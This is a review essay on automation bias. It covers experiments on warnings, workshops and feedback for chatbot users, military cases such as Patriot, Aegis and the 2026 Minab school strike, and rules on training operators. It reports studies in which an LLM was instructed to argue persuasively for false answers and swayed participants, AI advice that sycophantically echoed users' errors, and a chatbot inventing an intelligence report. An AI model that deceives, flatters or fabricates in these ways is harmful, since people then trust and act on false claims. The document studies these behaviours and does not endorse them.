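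In the first experiment, some participants first read a 174-word passage on why AI can be biased or make things up. The passage lowered their trust in AI-generated information, but the article influenced their views about as much as it did for people who had read no warning. ChatGPT's own disclaimer, that it can make mistakes and users should check important information, affected neither trust nor agreement.

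The second experiment used an article with invented experts and statistics, and a longer warning that described this kind of fabrication. Trust fell again. The article's influence also fell a little, but chance could explain the difference. A correction after the article, which described its arguments as misleading and summarised criticisms of the theory, significantly reduced the article's influence. When participants saw both the warning and the correction, the researchers detected no influence.

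The correction's effect (0.36 standard deviations) was not significantly larger than the warning's (0.25), so we can't conclude that corrections work and warnings do not. Corrections also can't replace training, because somebody has to discover an error before correcting it.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that people who read only the warning knew too little economics to find the flaws in the article. The Estonian students who rejected ChatGPT's wrong answers without finding the right ones had a similar problem. Spearing and colleagues never paired the warning with an accurate article, so their experiments cannot show whether the warning would also make people doubt true claims.

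Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, included both right and wrong advice. Their 400 participants answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. After each answer, they saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answer. One group saw the advice alone, and another also saw a sentence reminding them to verify it. A third saw the advice with uncertain words highlighted, and a fourth saw reasoning that didn't state the answer.

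On the logic questions, highlighting and leaving the answer unstated each led people to follow wrong advice significantly less often. People also seem to have followed correct advice less often, although that difference could be due to chance. Only the reminder to verify significantly improved the researchers' measure of appropriate reliance, and only on the logic questions.

That measure is the share of right advice people follow divided by the share of wrong advice they follow. It can rise when people become more sceptical without getting any better at telling right advice from wrong. Suppose people follow 80% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice, a ratio of 1.6. If a warning lowers those rates to 50% and 20%, the ratio rises to 2.5, but d′, which measures how well people tell the two apart, stays at 0.84.

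The reminder seems to have done more than this, because people who saw it followed more right advice and less wrong advice. This is one of the few signs that a simple warning can help people tell right advice from wrong. But the result is based on only two questions, and the same reminder did not help people tell them apart when they estimated beans. It is also unclear why the reminder worked, since it appeared with both good and bad advice. The word "Verify" in the cockpit experiment also appeared with both, and it made no difference.

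*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how people respond to an AI's errors and concludes that general warnings are among the easiest measures to introduce but have the weakest and most mixed effects. For example, it describes a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues in which a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice.

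Telling people where a system tends to fail looks more promising, because it shows them which answers to doubt. In a study by Cabrera and colleagues described in the review, this information helped people detect errors and rely on AI more appropriately in three kinds of task. For a general-purpose chatbot, though, someone would first have to find the weak spots, which may change with the next version.

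### Practice in a French school

A workshop can let people try a chatbot and see when its answers fall short. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils aged 13 to 15 learned how LLMs produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. In small groups, they then looked at a task and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would get a good answer, tried it and revised it if necessary.

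Two days later, 116 pupils worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Of these pupils, 76 had attended the workshop and 40 had not. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, which pupils could use or replace with their own. They did not know that half of the suggested prompts left out information the chatbot needed, so it was likely to give a vague or incomplete answer.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
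|---|---|---|
| Poor prompts accepted | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Good prompts accepted | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Follow-up question asked after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score (out of 20) | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The workshop pupils accepted significantly fewer poor prompts and about as many good ones. This is better than the result in Estonia, where the text seemed to put students off right answers at least as much as wrong ones. But the workshop's effect on poor prompts was not significantly different from its effect on good ones. Clerc and colleagues also calculated how well each pupil told the two kinds of prompt apart. The average d′ was 0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

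Pupils' judgements of the chatbot's replies provide better evidence of discrimination. Both groups judged replies more accurately when the prompt was good than when it was poor, and this difference was larger after the workshop. Clerc and colleagues interpret this as more accurate evaluation. However, they analysed only the cases in which pupils had accepted the suggested prompt. Workshop pupils had rejected more of the poor prompts, so the two groups judged replies to somewhat different sets of prompts.

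The workshop also seems to have taught pupils how to act on their doubts. Pupils who did not take it scored about four points lower on problems where they replaced a good prompt than on those where they kept it. Workshop pupils did not score lower when they replaced a good prompt, presumably because they knew what a prompt had to include.

None of this shows that the pupils could have spotted a planted falsehood. Pupils can notice a vague or incomplete answer relatively easily by comparing it with the question on the page, but a confident false answer may address every part of the question, so they can catch it only if they already know the right answer or check. Clerc and colleagues say that neither the workshop nor their measures covered checking facts against outside sources.

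The comparison is also weaker than a randomised trial because the school timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, so one group might have been better at science from the start. The analysis treated pupils as independent, although classmates share teachers and influence each other, so one lively class could have produced part of the difference.

Another 27 pupils, roughly a quarter of those who had attended the workshop, missed the test because of end-of-year scheduling. If they were less diligent than average, their absence would have made the workshop look more effective than it was. The bias may be small, since the comparison group also included only pupils who were present for the test. But pupils in the workshop group had to attend both the workshop and the test, so they may still have been more diligent than the comparison group.

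Training people to write prompts can improve the advice a chatbot gives them. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), sixty participants completed ranking tasks about survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant, both before and after such training. Their errors spread into the AI's replies, which made the advice and the final rankings worse. The training made the AI less likely to repeat a wrong ranking directly, but did not stop errors from spreading.

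A user who tells a chatbot their first answer may therefore mistake its repetition of that answer for independent confirmation. The experiment compared general training with training focused on this problem, so it cannot show how either would compare with no training. It does suggest teaching users to ask for the chatbot's answer before revealing their own.

### Learning whether the chatbot was right

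The Estonian students did not learn during the test which of ChatGPT's answers were wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), by Jones, Wong and colleagues, tested how much difference that information makes.

In their four experiments, participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They usually got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In the first three experiments the adviser was an LLM. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false statements.

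The first four conversations gave the LLM a track record of being always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's first answer. The table shows how often participants ended up agreeing with it on that last question.

| Experiment | Last question | Told the right answers? | LLM had always been right | Right half of the time | Always wrong |
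|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | One they were unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | One they were unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (203 students) | One they were right and very sure about | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 (203 students) | One they were right and very sure about | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

Without feedback, an LLM that had been wrong four times in a row was not significantly less persuasive in the second experiment than one that had always been right. The third experiment confirmed this by randomly assigning participants to receive feedback or not. The consistently wrong LLM talked 48% of participants without feedback out of a correct answer they had been about 95% sure of, compared with 21% of those who had learned the truth after each conversation.

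The paper's abstract cites two figures from the third experiment, 67% and 21%, as evidence that people learn to trust helpful LLMs more than unhelpful ones. The figures do support that claim, but they come from the last question, which the LLM answered wrongly in every group. So 67% of the participants who had learned to trust a helpful LLM gave up a right answer the first time it misled them, compared with 21% of those who had an unhelpful LLM and 38% of those who received no feedback.

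Feedback therefore made people less likely to follow the bad LLM's wrong advice but more likely to follow the good LLM's first mistake. Averaged across the two LLMs, participants followed the wrong advice about 44% of the time with feedback and 43% without it. It was reasonable for participants to defer somewhat on a third question to an LLM that had just corrected them on two they had felt confident about.

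Feedback taught participants which LLM to trust (a change in response bias) but did not improve their ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones (discrimination). In the first experiment, the LLM's last answer, given after four rounds of feedback, was right for some participants and wrong for others. Participants adopted 76% of the right answers and 82% of the wrong ones, so there is no sign that they could tell them apart.

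The design gave them little chance to do better, because the LLM's errors followed no pattern they could have learned from four questions. A more useful experiment would use a chatbot that is reliable on physics, say, and unreliable on probability. People who got feedback might then learn to accept its physics answers and check its answers on probability. That would be closer to calibrated trust, and to the simulator training in which operators learned how a particular aid could fail.

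Real chatbots are also right much more often than the always-wrong LLM. If a chatbot is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, about two-thirds of users will see no mistake in their first four answers. Feedback on those answers would mostly teach those users to trust the chatbot. To teach students where a chatbot fails, a teacher would have to choose examples with enough failures, and then tell students that errors are rarer in ordinary use.

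### Noticing an error without blaming the source

Participants without feedback did notice some of the false answers. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, they sided with the always-wrong LLM in 53% of disagreements and with the always-right one in 83%. They also said afterwards that the always-wrong LLM had made more incorrect statements. But on the last question, they followed both LLMs about equally often.

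Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be confident enough to reject a particular answer but not enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable. If so, training could teach people to keep track of the errors they notice. Even a short written tally might help, although nobody tested one in these experiments.

People were better at resisting false claims when they had been sure of their first answer. In the combined experiments, the LLM was about 17 percentage points more persuasive when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood among people who were 90% confident, but only about one point more persuasive among people who were 50% confident. This fits the evidence from medicine that knowing the task gives people an independent reason to doubt a particular answer.

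However, confidence is an unreliable substitute for knowledge. The researchers had chosen questions that people often get wrong, and 45% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were incorrect. Participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade in those subjects, but those who enjoyed effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade.

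The LLM's explanations made its wrong answers much more persuasive. In the third experiment, another 217 students saw only a one-line statement of the LLM's answer. On the last question, 17% of them adopted the wrong answer, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation with the LLM. Much of the older research on automation bias used similarly bare recommendations, so it may understate how persuasive a chatbot can be. However, these LLMs were trying to persuade students, and a chatbot that gives a wrong answer by mistake might give in more easily when a user objects.

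### Human advisers

The fourth experiment compared LLMs with human advisers. The researchers recruited American adults online, and 263 of them made decisions with advice from either GPT-5 or another participant. The human advisers also had to argue for whichever answer the researchers gave them. Everyone who received advice learned the right answer after each conversation, but nobody was told whether the adviser was human.

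| Adviser's answer adopted on the last question | LLM | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser had always been right | 90% | 51% |
| Adviser had been right half of the time | 55% | 45% |
| Adviser argued for the right answer | 78% | 65% |
| Adviser argued for the wrong answer | 63% | 33% |

Across all five conversations, participants ended up with the adviser's answer 83% of the time when the adviser was an LLM and 65% when it was a human. The LLM was already more persuasive in the first conversation, before either adviser had a track record. A perfect record then made the LLM much more persuasive and the human only slightly more.

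In the bottom two rows, d′ is about 0.4 for LLM advice and 0.8 for human advice. Participants may therefore have found it easier to tell when a human was wrong, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the difference is real, one plausible reason is that the human advisers were worse at defending falsehoods. They won only 26% of the time on the last question when arguing for a wrong answer they had rejected at the start.

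The human advisers in this comparison were ordinary members of the public who often knew little about the question, and their typical message was about a quarter as long as the LLM's. An experienced physics teacher might have been much more persuasive than either, so the comparison does not show that people trust AI more than human experts.

The AI label also seems to have mattered less than the quality of the argument. Nearly all participants who talked to the LLM recognised it as an AI, but those who talked to a human adviser did no better than chance at guessing whether the adviser was a human or an AI. People who mistook their human adviser for an AI were about as likely to be persuaded as those who did not. The X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues had a similar result.

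### Knowing about AI and overrating oneself

AI literacy training could also make people overconfident. Koch describes two studies by Fernandes and colleagues, with 246 and 452 participants, in which using AI raised people's scores on a reasoning test, but they overestimated those scores by about four points. Fernandes and colleagues also found that participants with higher AI literacy tended to be more confident and less accurate in judging their own results.

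This is a correlation among people who already differed in what they knew about AI, so it does not show that a course would cause overconfidence. People who use AI a lot may simply be used to getting good results. But the correlation is a reason to be careful with courses that measure success by how much participants say they have learned.

Such gains seem easy to produce. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people who did a role-playing exercise about how an LLM is trained rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 among 133 people who had not. The Estonian students who read the full text also felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, but they handled its answers no better. In the French school, pupils' self-reported familiarity with AI and attitudes to it were almost unrelated to their final scores.

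Bo and colleagues also found that, in some conditions, participants' confidence rose more after they had wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they had made the right choice. An organisation that reviews only the decisions that operators say they are unsure about could therefore miss many errors.

Blanchard and colleagues cite a survey of office workers in which those who were more confident in generative AI reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in their own ability to do the task reported more. These are self-reports too, but they suggest a good course should teach people how to check an answer without the AI, as well as how the AI works.

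### How long the lessons last

The French test took place two days after the workshop. The effects of the Estonian text, the warnings that Spearing and Bo tested, and the feedback in Jones's experiments were each measured within a single session. Readers are probably most alert to AI's errors just after finishing a passage about them.

The effects seem likely to fade. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer that appears with every answer, as they learn to ignore repeated false alarms. Using a good chatbot may also undo a lesson in doubt, because most of its answers are right. The effects don't always fade, though. In one of the Berlin experiments, students kept checking an aid even after their trust in it had recovered.

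People might keep writing complete prompts for longer than they keep doubting a chatbot's answers, since they can see the benefit of a complete prompt each time they write one. Clerc and colleagues call for studies of whether pupils remember what they learned and can apply it to new tasks. Such studies should test pupils after several months of ordinary chatbot use, when a habit of checking answers would have had time to fade.

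## Air defence crews and the Minab strike

Nearly all the experiments so far gave one person one piece of advice and left that person free to reject it. In a missile crew or a targeting headquarters, senior officers have already decided how many people will check the system's output, how long they have and what happens if nobody objects. These decisions can lead a crew to act on wrong outputs even if every operator judges well, and training the operators does not change the decisions.

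### Similar machines in two services

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis air defence systems work in much the same way, but the two services have run them very differently. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses the two systems to show how an organisation can build automation bias into its routines. Lauren Kahn also worked on the nine-country and West Point experiments.

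Both systems use radar to detect and track aircraft and missiles, and guide interceptor missiles towards them. Crews can choose how much to automate. At the lowest level, a person decides whether each radar track is friendly, hostile or unknown, using its position, speed, electronic emissions and response to identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment. At the next level, the system identifies the tracks. In semi-automatic mode, the system also picks out the threats, and a person decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, the system fires unless a person stops it.

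| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Navy doctrine preferred human decisions, and sailors could identify tracks by hand even in an autonomous mode |
| Training | Critics said it emphasised "rote drills" over judgement | Manuals stressed the sailor's responsibility and warned that equipment could fail |
| Authority | Operators supervised the system and could halt it | Several qualified officers and enlisted sailors worked on identifying a track |

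The choice between semi-automatic and automatic mode matters most when an operator is unsure, because hesitating prevents a launch in semi-automatic mode but permits one in automatic mode. Whether an operator's hesitation saves a friendly aircraft can therefore depend on a setting that someone else may have chosen.

The Army had a reason for its default because, as it noted in its guidance, crews have very little time to decide about a ballistic missile, and an operator who insists on checking one may respond too late.

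### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot entered the 2003 invasion of Iraq with a reputation for success in the 1991 Gulf War. It was then involved in three friendly fire incidents. In one, coalition forces fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site. In the other two, Patriot misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died.

In some of these incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, so an operator had to confirm the engagement before the system fired a missile. The system labelled a friendly aircraft as a threat, and the operator confirmed the engagement. In the laboratory studies, that confirmation would count as a commission error.

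The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, it found a series of failures, "some human and some machine", that lined up like the holes in slices of Swiss cheese. The board criticised the system's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software as poorly suited to the mission. Other researchers focused more on the crews. One concluded that the operators showed automation bias, and another that a semi-automatic system with badly trained staff is in practice fully automatic.

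How far a crew can trust the system's hostile labels depends on the mission, because the mission affects how many of the tracked objects are hostile. Suppose a battery tracks 1,000 objects, only 5 of which are hostile, and the system labels 99% of all objects correctly. It will label the 5 real threats and about 10 friendly aircraft as hostile, so two in three of its hostile labels will be wrong. If 500 of the 1,000 objects were hostile, 99% of its hostile labels would be right. Crews who had learned to trust the system "without question", in the words of one account of the Patriot operators, would do well in the second case and terribly in the first, even though neither they nor the machine had changed.

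It is therefore hard to say how much of the error was due to the operators. To show that they were biased, an inquiry would have to show that they had good evidence against the label and time to use it. The Board's criticism of the displays suggests that the operators may not have had that evidence, at least not in a form they could use in seconds.

### Iran Air Flight 655

The Navy preferred human judgement, but this did not prevent an even deadlier mistake. In July 1988, during the Iran-Iraq war, the crew of the USS Vincennes, one of the first ships to carry Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people.

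The crew were fighting Iranian vessels at the time. Intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before. Aegis tracked the airliner after take-off and, according to the analysis that Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita cite, correctly showed it as a climbing civilian aircraft. Crew members nevertheless reported a military aircraft descending as an attacker might, and the ship fired because of those reports.

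O'Connor (2026) notes in the Newsweek article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that later investigations blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel. The CSET report presents the case as an example of bias against automation. But it also says that the crew did not seem to recognise what the system was showing them, which is a different problem, because people have to take in a reading before they can distrust it. If the crew misread the display or expected an attack so strongly that they saw one, telling them that Aegis was reliable would not have helped much. Several students in the Berlin experiments made a similar mistake when they opened the right display and remembered a normal reading that had not been there.

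The Navy's training material also shows that distrust of equipment does not always make people more cautious about firing. In a 1991 manual, the Navy warned sailors that IFF equipment might be faulty and told them to get as many air units as possible onto a contact that did not respond. If time was short, however, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A sailor following this rule could therefore fire despite doubting the equipment. The manual appeared three years after the shooting, so the Vincennes crew may have been taught something different.

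This comparison does not show that either service's approach is safer. The disasters happened 15 years apart, one on land and one at sea, against different enemies. Calculating an error rate for either system would also require knowing how many tracks its crews handled correctly.

### What is known about the Minab strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, recorded at least 157 dead, most of them children, and 95 wounded as of its last update on 8 October. O'Connor reports 156 civilians killed, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to Egypt Independent.

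The school had once shared a site with an Iranian Revolutionary Guards base. The New York Times (2026) found that its building was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016, and that satellite images showed new public entrances and a painted sports field. The US Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building a military target when it passed its coding to Central Command, the headquarters that ran the war.

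Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, summarises an investigation by Bloomberg. Bloomberg reported that one analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. It also reported that the school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

The AI system is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built to combine intelligence and speed up decisions. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon used it to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. With Maven's help, US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. According to Bloomberg's sources, Central Command entered the Minab site into Maven with other candidates, and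 Maven recommended it as a target for the first day.

Those sources, officials involved in the Pentagon's review, said that some Central Command personnel had relied too heavily on Maven and that some users expected it to flag old records or contradictory intelligence. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

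CNN reported the final decision differently. Its sources said that senior commanders, for "expediency", bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date. Two of the sources said that bypassing the warnings contributed directly to the strike.

The Pentagon had still not published its findings on 26 November, when O'Connor's article appeared. Investigators had submitted them to Central Command in April, and an official said the delay that followed was due to a need to look further into failures that went back years. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress demanded the findings' release in July.

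### Whether Maven's users were biased

No published inquiry has shown that automation bias caused the strike. The claim that people relied too much on Maven comes from unnamed officials describing an unreleased report, who also cited bad intelligence and outdated satellite images. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, quotes former military officials and others who blame people rather than AI.

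If the officials are right, one of the mistakes was an omission error. Users expected a warning about old data and, when none appeared, assumed the data were current. Instruction failed to reduce omission errors in the cockpit experiments, but this one might have been unusually easy to prevent because Maven apparently did not check for old records. A short briefing could have told users not to expect a warning.

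Palantir has since added functions that look for inconsistencies and for reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. This is probably an improvement, but it also gives users a better reason to relax when no warning appears.

CNN's account, however, suggests that the commanders had a warning and chose to go ahead. If so, they did not need to learn when to doubt an output. The United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran also described something closer to recklessness than misplaced trust. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and attacked anyway, which would be a war crime. CNN's and Bloomberg's accounts could both be true of different people, since an analyst may have relied on the lack of a warning from Maven while a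 commander waived a warning elsewhere.

Even without Maven, an officer working through the same records by hand might have chosen the same building, because the wrong label was in the database years before the war. Lawfare notes that in Afghanistan, before Maven had its present role, US forces killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in a mistaken strike in 2021. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI did not necessarily create the bad intelligence but turned it into decisions faster and left fewer chances to verify it. This seems the most plausible account of Maven's role, although it too cannot be confirmed without the Pentagon's evidence.

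Torpey's article also describes a clearer case of AI error than Minab, where people had supplied the false information. A special operations analyst used a chatbot that generated a false report of nuclear weapon components on a Chinese-flagged ship bound for Iran.

### Minutes per target

Even a reviewer who is good at finding errors needs time to look for them. If, for illustration, 20 reviewers each worked 12 hours a day and did nothing but check targets, they would have 14,400 minutes between them, or 14.4 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. The last column of the table uses 400 targets a day, roughly the average for the rest of the first month. The total had reached 13,000 by the end of that month.

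| Reviewers (assumed) | Minutes per target, 1,000 a day | Minutes per target, 400 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 7.2 | 18 |
| 20 | 14.4 | 36 |
| 50 | 36 | 90 |

The real number of reviewers may have been quite different, but the first two rows correspond to a reported cut in one relevant team. ProPublica reports that Central Command's ten-person team for reducing civilian harm shrank to one, with "a handful" of posts refilled for the Iran campaign. According to TribLive, a Central Command spokesman denied that only one person had the job but would not say more. At the first day's pace, one person would have had 43 seconds per target, though the team would not normally have checked every target. Bloomberg's sources said that none of the Pentagon's civilian harm staff reviewed the Minab site before the launch.

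Now suppose a proper check takes 30 minutes, including a look at recent images and public maps. Twenty reviewers could then check only 480 of the 1,000 targets. If 20 of the 1,000 are mistakes, spread evenly, and a full check has a 90% chance of catching a mistake, the reviewers will catch about 9 and miss about 11. The next table shows how different remedies would change these numbers.

| Reviewers and method | Mistaken targets missed (of 20) |
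|---|---|
| 20 reviewers who catch 90% of the mistakes they check | 11.4 |
| 20 reviewers whom training has made perfect | 10.4 |
| 42 reviewers who catch 90% | 2 |
| 20 reviewers who catch 90% and check the most doubtful targets first | 6.5 |

Perfect training catches only one more mistaken target, because more than half of the targets are never checked. The last row assumes that some way of ranking the targets, such as by the age of their images, puts 15 of the 20 mistakes among the 480 that reviewers examine. Software might be good at this ranking. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that some targeting experts favour software that would automatically compare targets with services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. A public map is also a more useful check than a second reading of the same database, since ten reviewers who consult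 the same outdated record will probably make the same mistake.

Tempo does not fully explain the Minab strike. Staff can prepare the opening targets of a war in advance, and the record had been wrong for about a decade, so there was plenty of time to correct it. However, Bloomberg's sources said that the demand for an overwhelming first day left less time for additional confirmation, and that work on target lists, which once took hours, now took minutes.

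Slower checking also has a military disadvantage, because an enemy can move or use its weapons while reviewers look at maps. It is unclear how large that disadvantage would have been in Iran. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. By July the head of Central Command was reportedly telling Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted.

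### Orders to accept the output

A rule can also prevent operators from acting on their own judgement. Two hypothetical crews each receive 100 recommendations to fire, 10 of them wrong. The first crew trusts the system and approves all 100. The second recognises 8 of the 10 mistakes but approves all 100 because it has orders to. Someone who counted only approvals would conclude that both crews had severe automation bias, although the second was very good at telling right advice from wrong.

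Training the first crew to judge as well as the second would save nobody while the orders remained in force. The West Point researchers gave a similar warning about standing procedures, but they could not test it in their experiment because the cadets could answer as they liked.

Orders like these are sometimes sensible. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes F/A-18 pilots taking off by catapult from aircraft carriers. The flight computer sets the angle needed to clear the deck, and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The Navy's manual therefore tells pilots to keep their hands off the stick and "remain out of the loop" while they monitor the launch. Pilots who obey accept the computer's output every time, but this is not automation bias because the computer's accuracy warrants it.

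The Patriot default followed similar reasoning and may well have been right for ballistic missiles, but it was much less suitable when friendly aircraft were flying in the area. People who write such a rule decide thousands of future cases at once, so they need to know how often the system will be wrong in the conditions where crews will use it. An operator who sees that those conditions have changed may have no authority to depart from the rule.

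Most organisations pressure people less openly, through deadlines, quotas or a commander's impatience. The reported 20-second approvals of targets from Israel's Lavender system could reflect such pressure, trust in the machine, or both. To tell these causes apart, an armed force could have reviewers record their own judgement of each target before approving it. If reviewers often approved targets they had marked as doubtful, the cause would be their orders or workload. If they marked mistaken targets as sound, the force would have reason to examine their training, displays or the intelligence itself.

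Such records would be useful only if someone later found out which targets had been mistakes. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) analysed early US experiments with military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that the AI had reduced civilian harm. Reviewers who never learn how their decisions turned out are in much the same position as the students who received no feedback and kept following the advice of a chatbot that was always wrong.

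## Rules that rely on trained operators

Government rules on AI in weapons, hospitals and offices usually require training for the people who use it. Few require a check afterwards of whether those people can tell a wrong output from a right one.

### International texts on military AI

The clearest commitment on automation bias is in the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States developed. States that endorse it agree to train everyone who uses military AI or approves its use, including commanders. The training should help people understand what a system can and cannot do, make judgements that fit the situation, and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". Including commanders is sensible because they can dismiss a warning that an operator would have followed.

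The declaration is not legally binding. According to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), 32 states had endorsed it by 1 November 2023. They agree to test their AI rigorously throughout its life, but they don't commit to testing the people they have trained. They also promise to publish "appropriate information" about how they carry out the declaration's measures. This information could include test results but doesn't have to.

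At the United Nations, a group of government experts has been drafting elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. In its 2023 report, the group called for adequate training for human operators, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The CCW GGE LAWS *Rolling Text* (2025), the group's draft of 18 December, extends training to the responsible chain of command. Under a separate clause, states are to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible", which allows remedies other than training, such as better displays or lighter workloads.

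In an August 2026 working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC 2026) urged states to keep the draft's elements as a baseline. On 4 September, Human Rights Watch (2026) asked them to preserve the references to bias and the provisions on predictable, reliable and explainable weapons. On the last day of the September talks, American and Russian diplomats had several safeguards deleted, including provisions on predictability, reliability and human review of AI-identified targets before a strike, according to a Washington Post report that Tan (2026) summarised for the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

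Tan does not list the training and automation bias clauses among the deletions, but the list is partial. Even if those clauses survived, losing the review requirement would weaken them, because training people to spot mistaken targets helps only if someone has to check the targets.

Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty, counts more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. States were due to discuss a binding treaty in November 2026. The text creates no legal duty to train anyone.

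### American rules

US military policy is more detailed. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires the armed services to certify that operators are trained in a system's capabilities, doctrine and procedures. The services must also review that training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the system's limits in realistic conditions, including when an adversary interferes with it. The directive does not mention automation bias.

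The directive requires three senior officials to verify, before the military fields certain autonomous weapons, that the displays, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgement. This requirement comes closer to measuring the result than the international texts do. But the directive does not define a successful demonstration, so a crew could apparently pass in an exercise in which the system was always right.

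This senior review also does not cover semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, or supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden attack. Patriot and Aegis seem to be exempt, at least when their crews use them against missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, which probably leaves out targeting software such as Maven. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, discusses treating the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. If the Pentagon adopted that definition, its duty to certify operators could extend to the analysts who review a list of targets.

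A new version of the 2023 directive may change some of this. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The deadline passed on 3 September, and the government had not published a new version by late September, according to Tan. In *Winning by the Rules*, a 23 September article on weapons reviews, Wood and Hamilton (2026) still treat the 2023 directive as current policy.

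The memorandum also replaced the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security and its guidance, and ordered a new curriculum within 120 days, by 3 October. The curriculum is AI literacy training for "relevant personnel" across the military and intelligence agencies, who are to learn how to use AI in line with official guidance and keep up with its capabilities and limitations. The memorandum calls for standard methods of testing AI systems, but not for tests of the people who complete the curriculum.

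The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that would write the directive's standard of human judgement into law. The bill would also require systems to keep records of how they selected targets, and set up a repository of failures and near misses. Trainers could use both to show operators how a system goes wrong in practice.

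The Senate draft would also have the Pentagon assess whether using AI erodes essential warfighting skills. Operators who lost those skills would find it harder to check the AI's output. The House version was less extensive, and the Arms Control Association considered it uncertain whether the Senate provisions would reach final passage.

### The European Union's civilian rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It can cover a hospital's diagnostic software but not a system that an army uses only for targeting.

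The 2024 wording of Article 4 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that provide or use AI to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among the people who operate it for them. These measures must take account of people's experience and the setting in which the AI is used. The duty began to apply on 2 February 2025.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their outputs and remain aware of automation bias, a term used in the Act. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

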